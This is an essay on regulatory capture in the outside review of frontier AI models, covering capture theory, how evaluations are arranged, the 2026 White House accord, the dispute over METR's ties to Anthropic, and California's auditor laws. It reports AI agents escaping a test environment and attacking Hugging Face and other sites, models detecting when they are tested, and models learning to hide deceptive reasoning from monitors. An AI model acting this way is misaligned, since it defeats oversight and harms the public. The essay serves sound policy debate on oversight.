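# Regulatory capture in AI governance: how a few developers can shape which outside experts are trusted

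## What regulatory capture is, and who reviews frontier AI

Regulatory capture occurs when oversight of an industry comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain government agencies such as railway commissions, airline boards and bank supervisors. Even without bribery, an agency can favor an industry because its staff hope for jobs there, because it depends on companies for information, or because its officials have slowly come to see problems the way the companies do. Scholars call this last cause cultural capture.

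Artificial intelligence is an unusual case for regulatory capture because much of its oversight is private. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known as frontier developers. Outside reviewers, also called evaluators, auditors or assessors, examine their models and safety practices, and most of those who see anything confidential do so by arrangement with the developer. If governments and the public rely on these reviewers' reports, a developer that can shape the reviewers' work has some of the influence that a regulated company might have over its regulator. Evidence is needed to establish whether developers use that influence against the public, and scholars of capture have argued for decades about how much is enough.

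### Stigler's theory and the problem of proof

The modern theory starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An industry can want four things from the state: a subsidy, a barrier against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Stigler expected politically strong industries to prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy would soon attract new firms to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board,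 which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with this because voting on every such question would take far too much effort, so they give their representatives wide discretion.

Stigler also offered statistics on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where long rail hauls meant that trucks competed less with trains, and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

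That pattern fits a story in which railways leaned on state governments. But does it prove one? Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this style of argument proves too little. Almost any policy makes somebody richer, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will find some. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A claim of capture should therefore do three things:

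1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that someone could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Most accusations of regulatory capture fail to establish intent. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would eventually adopt the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected them to. Another supposedly classic example dates from 1927, when federal radio regulators refused to widen the broadcast band,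 allegedly to please incumbent broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination of the historical record found no improper pressure from broadcasters, and that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard will miss some real cases of capture. This problem is likely to be worse in AI than in most industries, because the contracts and negotiations that would reveal a developer's intent are mostly private.

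Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a regulation yields benefits B at a cost K, and capture destroys value C. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some threshold η. Capture is weak if B − K − C is still at least η, and strong if it is lower. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of zero, capture that wastes 3 is weak. The public still benefits from the regulation, so weak capture calls for repair. Capture that wastes 7 is strong, and the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new regime. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, though they have little evidence to go on. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, a survey of the theory and the evidence, had called the empirical evidence scarce, and eight years later they thought that was still broadly right.

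Capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. Stigler worried about incumbents who obtain rules to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think the more common danger now is "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or never written. People accuse AI developers of both, often calling each one "capture".

### Why the idea reaches private reviewers

This account of capture also applies to overseers that are not government agencies. Dal Bó's survey uses a three-tier model, which in its standard version has a legislature at the top, an agency in the middle and a firm at the bottom. The firm knows things about itself that the legislature does not, and the agency can discover some of them. The firm gains if the agency keeps a damaging discovery quiet, so it has a reason to reward the agency for silence. A developer has the same incentive when an outside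 reviewer takes the agency's place and reports to governments, customers and the public.

Moss and Carpenter describe a related route, in which an industry influences the profession that an agency turns to for expertise and appointments. Honest officials can then receive biased advice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which lists academics, think tanks, the media, private regulators and the public as possible intermediaries. In their account, capture requires that the influence pass through the intermediary into policy and that the policy harm the public. A developer gains only publicity from a flattering report that nobody acts on. The reviewer may well have a conflict of interest, but regulation has not been captured until somebody with public responsibilities relies on the report.

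Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 sets of policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom were affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think American AI policy reflected capture, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. The industry's power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and its influence over academics came up in ten. Most interviewees who discussed outcomes feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience. The interviews also predate nearly everything that has made outside reviewers important, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence about the present.

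Another difficulty in applying the idea to AI is how to measure the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring it by the statutes that Congress has passed. No federal statute requires an outside review of a frontier model, so there is no statutory purpose to judge a reviewer against. Anyone who alleges capture here has to propose a standard and defend it. A modest standard would be whether reviews find serious dangers when they exist, and whether the people who depend on the reviews learn of those dangers.

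### Who does the reviewing

Small organisations, most of them nonprofits, do much of the specialist work. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking help from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC (2026). METR, probably the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Other groups focus on one subject, such as SecureBio, which evaluates models' abilities in biology. Some reviewers are commercial. Vals AI, a startup that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, has about 30 employees, and the consulting firm Accenture is placing staff from its AI business, Faculty, inside Anthropic. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

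Governments also review models, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to voluntarily share advanced models with the government, Newsday reported. The framework behind that process is confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Their concern is close to Stigler's original worry, since a rulebook that only the large incumbents understand could hold back newcomers. A finding of capture would require evidence that the incumbents wanted the rulebook kept private.

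### How a review runs, step by step

The first step is choosing the reviewer, and the developer controls that choice whenever the review needs anything confidential. Anyone can test a product already on sale, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments use only public products and public information. Such assessments rarely reveal the exact conditions under which a developer ran its own evaluations, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. A reviewer needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the inside of any model.

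Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically write a custom contract for each review, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in more and better-protected auditing, but they are also among the few people in a position to know how these reviews are arranged. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

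The developer then decides which version of the model the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer may look at internal records or talk to staff, and how long the access lasts. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that reviewers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had less when it examined OpenAI's Astra model. It agreed with OpenAI on five business days and cut down its plans to fit, but received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, 20 business days or more are often necessary. The public knows about the shortfall only because SecureBio had adopted AEF-1 and filled in the standard's disclosure.

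Reviewers have the most control over the testing itself. They put questions or staged scenarios to the model and analyse the responses. Some look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and others for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Some reviews cover the company's safety procedures instead. Even at this step, reviewers depend on what the developer supplies. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

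Reviews of frontier AI are weak partly for reasons that have nothing to do with developers' influence. A weak review is poor evidence of capture if no one could have done a better one. Evaluators told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

After testing, the company comments on the findings. This lets it correct reviewers' mistakes and keep trade secrets and security weaknesses out of the report, but it also gives the company an obvious opportunity to pressure the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. How well the reviewer can resist pressure in practice depends on the contract.

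Publication is the last step, and the developer controls much of it. When a company releases a model, it usually issues a "system card", a report that often mentions outside results with little detail on how the reviewers reached them. Some reviewers also publish their full reports on their own websites. There is no common standard for what a report must include. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now."

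### The events of 2026 and the White House accord

These arrangements attracted little attention until the summer of 2026. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most running on an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). Other hacks by OpenAI agents became public, including one against an Australian government website. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and proposed, as a first step, that outside reviewers work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House.

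The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside review, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the main clauses. For the outside review, each company promises to bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who will check whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

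A reviewer could confirm that every control works as the company intended without asking whether the controls are good enough. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the clauses that ANI quotes requires anyone to publish them. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord names no auditors, sets no testing standards, creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Companies can pick their own auditor without any government licence, which the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts as an advantage over the usual licensing schemes.

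Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The Cato Institute thinks the Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish a company that publicly made these promises and then broke them. Trump also spoke of naming someone to oversee the agreement and a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

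The accord matters to the question of capture mainly because it creates the reliance that Wei and colleagues' condition requires. The federal government has now endorsed private reviews, on terms that the developers largely set, as a main safeguard for frontier AI. It is harder to say whether the industry brought this about to the public's detriment. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, which would fit corrosive capture. But the accord's text leaves room for turning the four layers into law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported California legislation on independent reviewers. Anthropic did so in August, while the bills were pending, and OpenAI formally endorsed them in September, on the day the governor signed them.

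## Can reviewers close to the companies be independent? The opposing views

Who should review frontier AI became a public dispute in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside reviewers to work inside AI companies. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied in a post on X, reproduced by Townhall (2026), that METR, the reviewer Amodei had mentioned, was not independent. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their models worried them. If they would not do so without their preferred regulations, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

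Sacks worries mainly about competition. Other critics, who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, complain that outside reviews make it easier for companies to keep building it. Defenders of the reviews, including Amodei and several of the reviewers, reply that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims only if they know a great deal about how developers work. People who know that much usually have some connection to the industry.

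### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wants every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders permanent access much like an employee's, including "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted in a Townhall column. These embedded reviewers would check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend, and would examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Amodei thinks they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

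Embedding reviewers was the first part of Amodei's larger plan to slow AI down. He also wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and wants governments to seek a wider international agreement. A company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too, and the embedded reviewers would provide a way to check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile reply to Amodei's essay, quotes him calling the reviewers the key step for making such promises verifiable. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

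Amodei also asked for legislation, but he thought laws would take too long and that companies should start voluntarily in the meantime. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed with Amodei, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

### Sacks and the market critics

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of capture in October 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar". He wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The dispute seems to have started with SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only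 major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. In September 2026 Sacks extended the charge to the reviewers: "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff."

The Townhall column, by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, contains a fuller version of the argument. Erickson discloses at the end that he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to connect the threads, and that Claude wrote nearly all of the column. A chatbot asked to find connections will usually find them, so Claude's verdict adds no weight to the charge. But the column does lay out the argument step by step. People with money in Anthropic also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation and that would supply the government with experts. Amodei has already named the kind of reviewer he wants. Reviews are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb and startups cannot.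 If Congress made approval a condition of building large models, Anthropic would therefore be approved and many of its rivals would not. This would be the barrier to entry that Stigler expected strong industries to seek.

METR's funding rules answer part of the complaint about donors. METR states on its website that it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees, although it uses significant free access to the companies' models. The rules do not exclude investors, who were half of Sacks's complaint. It is unclear whether a shared donor gives a reviewer the wrong incentives, because somebody who holds Anthropic shares and gives money to METR may want a flattering report, or may be frightened of AI and want an honest one. The accusation has spread much faster than the evidence for it. A post about these donors by the Substack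 writer Kevin Bass drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which had not evaluated whether it was true.

The complaint that Anthropic chose its own examiner is harder to answer. Amodei mentioned METR only as an example, and Anthropic's first embedded reviewer was Accenture, but Anthropic chose both. Erickson ends by suggesting that someone in Congress should ask who hired the reviewer.

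The argument about costs depends on how a law treats small companies. If a thorough review cost $2 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the review, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend 20%. Anthropic replied in 2025, through its co-founder Jack Clark, that simple rules with thresholds can protect startups. According to Lawfare, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a similar law in New York, reserve their requirements for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden. Large customers might, for instance, expect a review from every supplier even if the law doesn't require one.

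Erickson's column, however, concerns a threshold based on model size. A startup that trains a large model before it has many customers would escape a revenue threshold but might not escape a size threshold. Anthropic's record of supporting revenue thresholds is therefore decent evidence against the claim that it wants to crush startups, but it does not show what would happen under a federal law with a different test.

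The column's argument is weaker when it names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion last year, so it could easily afford an audit. Any danger to Meta would have to come from the approval process itself. Meta releases some of its models for anyone to download, and an agency could decide that this is too risky to allow. Such a decision, whether good or bad, would have little to do with the cost of reviews.

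Sacks also accused the two companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. This argument has some merit. Members of a cartel always have a reason to cheat by quietly producing more than they agreed to, so a cartel works best when somebody can watch them. Embedded reviewers would watch whether AI companies were keeping to an agreed pace. A sincere safety agreement and a cartel would need much the same monitoring. They differ in whether the public gains from the slowdown, which an observer could not tell by looking at the reviewers alone.

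Amodei wrote openly that, because of antitrust law, it would help if the US government mediated the companies' talks, or at least made them possible. Erickson treats this sentence as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case, since it shows that Amodei knows what competitors may not lawfully discuss among themselves. But someone who wanted to coordinate on safety within the law would write the same thing. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the sentence shows that Amodei intended to involve the government, but not whether he meant to benefit the industry at the public's expense.

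Sacks's own test has a similar weakness. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. Either company can slow down, but it can't be sure that the other will do the same. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its rival, and might make nobody safer if the rival carried on. A sincere company could therefore fail Sacks's test. Anthropic did commit to the embedded reviewers without waiting for anyone else, which is the part of the plan it could carry out alone.

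The market critics would rely on product liability instead of reviews. Sacks pointed out that the companies face enormous claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish companies whose models behave unpredictably. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so a startup with a harmless product pays little. But courts award damages only after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Amodei feared that swarms of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. Reviews and liability can also coexist. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would override liability, but Erickson's only evidence is that Amodei's essay did not mention the subject.

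### The safety critics and the burden of proof

Some people who fear AI much more than Sacks does also object to the reviews, because they think the reviews put the burden of proof in the wrong place. A reviewer who tests a model for dangerous abilities in effect assumes that the company may carry on unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous. But in 2023 many leading AI researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and experts still disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The critics argue that, given this worry and disagreement, the company should have to show that its work is safe before it continues.

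Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal when tests are weak. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a review catches half of all dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the review finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 11%. The company can then release the model if the public must prove danger, but not if the company must show that the risk is below 1%. To meet that standard with a clean result, the review would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models, and few people would claim that current reviews come close.

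Reviewers themselves concede much of this. Britain's AI Security Institute does not aim to declare any system "safe". Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which explains how the group expected its work to reduce risk, lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible drawbacks. It also says that auditors' recommendations need the backing of regulatory authority to improve safety. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asks readers not to think of METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and describes that early work as informal pilots. The safety critics conclude that reviews are of little use until a law requires someone to act on them. They suspect that reviews also make such a law less likely, by absorbing money and talent that might otherwise go into campaigning for one, and by giving the public the impression that somebody is already in charge.

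One good reply is that reviewers did not put the burden of proof on the public. In most countries a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so anyone who wants AI companies to prove safety must first persuade legislators. Evidence from reviews is one of the better ways to do that. Another good reply is that legislators find it easier to require something that already exists, so today's voluntary reviews are practice for compulsory ones. American drug makers have had to prove since 1962 that their products are both safe and effective, but that requirement came after a disaster and built on decades of earlier regulation.

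Some rules have followed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act specifies when developers need an independent assessment. According to NPR, the Act itself recommends outside reviewers for large developers but does not require them. So reviews do not seem to have prevented regulation, at least in Europe, though no one knows whether it would have been stronger without them.

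Amodei has moved some way toward the critics. In June 2026, three months before the essay on pacing, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs and requires manufacturers to show that their planes are safe before they carry passengers. This is fairly close to what the safety critics want, but it is also the kind of federal approval process that the market critics call a moat. No single concession by Anthropic could satisfy both groups, because they disagree about whether AI companies face too little regulation or are about to face too much.

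In November, Amodei published a second essay on the subject, naming five elements he thinks effective legislation should contain. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he presented them as a minimum and opposed any broad federal law that would override stricter state rules. A company that simply wanted weak national rules would be unlikely to oppose such a law.

### Who has the bargaining power?

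Even a reviewer that is honest, well funded and free of personal ties may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers. Kokotajlo made this point to NPR, saying that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He said that what a reviewer will accept depends on its sense of dignity. He proposes a law that requires outside reviews and specifies how extensive they should be.

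Scholars who study corporate influence worry more broadly about companies' power to set the agenda, which came up often in Wei and colleagues' interviews. A company with this power would rarely need to censor a report, because it could decide which questions are worth asking and supply models and data to the people who ask them.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support Kokotajlo. In September, Amodei promised that reviewers could publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

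Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in limited categories such as customer data, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it has removed and whether it thinks that was justified.

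However, only METR gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system with METR at the top. Reviewers in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and do not need permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from newer reviewers while the two sides establish a working relationship.

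On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi called the partners credible but said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Apollo's team of six, for example, will stay for four months, whereas Amodei had called for permanent reviewers.

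"All the bargaining power" is therefore a little too strong. METR, a well-known reviewer, obtained good terms from Anthropic when the press was watching and the chief executive had made a public promise. But METR had no way to compel Anthropic to keep that promise, and a less famous reviewer has less to bargain with.

### The case for reviewers who know the companies

Defenders of the current reviewers argue that the work calls for people who know how large models are trained. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, makes this case in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an appeal for donations. Part of METR's job is to assess companies' arguments that their models are safe. She writes that these arguments are growing more complex and increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and developed its safeguards. Someone who has never trained a large model may not notice that an important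 detail is missing. So METR tries to hire people who could otherwise work at a frontier developer, and has to compete with the developers' salaries.

A company might report that its model never showed signs of deception in its written reasoning and is therefore probably honest. An outsider could confirm that the records contain no such signs. An experienced researcher would also ask whether the company had penalized the model during training for writing down deceptive thoughts, since that could have taught it to leave them out. The records would look the same whether the model was honest or had learned to omit those thoughts. A reviewer therefore needs the expertise to ask about this and access to the training process to find the answer.

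Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, made a similar point to NPR about individual reviewers. Reviewers need expertise, he said, and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of the people they review. His view should carry some weight because he comes from outside the small AI safety community, and because companies also employ many of the experts in nuclear engineering.

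The argument shows that excluding everyone who has ever worked in the industry would rule out too many good reviewers, but not that every other tie is unavoidable. A person can learn how to train models at OpenAI and then sell any shares in the company, move to a different office, and decline to review former colleagues. Barnes admits that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". When she wrote, METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, subject to some limits. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, apparently without losing expertise, which suggests that at least some ties can be avoided.

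Gyges thinks METR falls far short of the standard that other professions would require. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to stand aside, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to do the same if accountants' rules applied to its staff who deal with Anthropic. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Gyges praises this disclosure but suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The suggestion is sensible even if one rejects the rest of the criticism.

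Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors "a malicious lie". Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's employees work inside Anthropic at its invitation, and they know Anthropic could withdraw it. Gyges also puts METR's entire staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that METR could even record everything the company does. Gyges finds it odd to call the arrangement regulatory capture at all, because METR was never a regulator.

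The comparison with bank supervisors is misleading about authority, and Anthropic repeated it in October when it announced METR's access. Amodei seems to have had in mind where supervisors sit and what they see, and on those points the comparison is fair. Six people with good access can also learn things that hundreds without it cannot. But banks take their supervisors seriously mostly because supervisors can impose penalties, which METR cannot do.

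Working inside a company may also make reviewers more lenient. In 2023 Apollo argued for outside auditors partly because a company's own auditors may go easy on their colleagues to avoid seeming to slow everyone down. Embedded reviewers share an office with those colleagues. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. This should help METR find things out, but over several months it could also make METR's staff feel and behave more like colleagues. The defenders are probably right that closeness helps reviewers learn more, but they have said much less about how to keep it from affecting reviewers' conclusions.

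### Five questions on which the views part

Much of this dispute is about facts, and other industries that have long faced similar problems provide some evidence. The dispute centers on five questions.

1. **Payment.** Does it matter if the company under review pays its reviewer? METR refuses such payment, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains the opposite view, that reviewers should receive fair compensation as they do in established industries. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

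2. **Access.** Does a developer's control over what reviewers see and publish change what they find? Kokotajlo thinks that it must. Anthropic would point to METR's right to publish without approval.

3. **Personal ties.** Do shared careers, friendships and donors bias reviewers, or are they mostly a harmless result of expertise? Sacks and Gyges infer bias from the ties themselves. Bloomfield expects to find ties wherever there is competence.

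4. **Concentration.** What happens when there are only a few developers and a few qualified reviewers? METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a falling-out with either would cost it a large part of its view of the frontier. The market critics add that compulsory reviews could make the number of developers even smaller.

5. **Public or private review.** Would a government body be harder for the industry to influence than a private one? Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, observe that as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony, and that could work with groups such as METR. Sacks would expect the industry to capture a body of that kind as well.

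## Who should appoint the reviewers: the competing proposals

A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The September accord lets each company pick its own auditor. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that advocates of regulation think leaving safety to the companies is too risky. Several legislators, academics and executives have proposed that somebody else choose the reviewers, or at least decide who is eligible.

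A developer that has no say in who reviews it can still put pressure on the reviewer if it pays for the review, decides what the reviewer may see, or can end the review. Most of the competing proposals take some of these powers away from developers but not all of them.

### Licensed private verifiers

Most of the American bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet its safety goals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, describes the main versions of the idea. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that answer to the government. The policy analyst Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. Fathom, the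 nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, turned Ball's version into a model bill.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government would decide what counts as safe enough and license several competing independent verification organisations (IVOs). A developer would go to one of these IVOs, which would examine its models with the IVO's own tools and methods instead of just checking the company's paperwork. If the models passed, the developer would get a certificate that customers could trust and that may help it in court.

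Supporters think this suits AI because agencies understand the models less well than the labs do, and a rule Congress writes today may soon be out of date. They argue that IVOs would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to improve their methods.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that certifies them, which gives the IVO a financial reason to be lenient. Competition could make this worse, since the most lenient IVO might get the most work.

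In a press release, Fathom (2026) answered that IVOs would also have to satisfy the government, which could revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of losing a licence should deter failures that happen often enough to be noticed, but it is a much weaker deterrent against rare catastrophes. Suppose a careless IVO approves models that together carry a 2% chance of disaster each year. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and until one happens the careless IVO will look as good as a careful one. The government would have to check the IVO's work directly instead of waiting for it to fail.

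Fathom concedes part of this. It wants compulsory reviews where a catastrophe is possible and voluntary ones for ordinary harms to people and property, and it thinks a competitive market suits the voluntary reviews better. It also leaves open whether there should be several IVOs or only one. This is a large concession, because competition was one of the main reasons for preferring private verifiers to an agency.

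### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on this subject on September 9, 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for the state to designate IVOs. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

SB 813 passed, but without the provisions that AI Frontiers was describing when it reported that the bill had failed. An early version would have required the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have protected the developer if somebody later sued. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this protection as civil immunity. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a version in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person could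 show otherwise. Legislators removed the legal protection and the attorney general's role. They considered creating a new state commission, but gave the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Possible grounds for removal include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

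SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. A developer that dislikes one IVO can go to another, and it negotiates in its contract what the IVO may see. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

AB 1405 adds rules about auditors' personal and business ties. According to CalMatters, a registered auditor may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. Auditors must also turn down work if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. Breaking these rules is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general.

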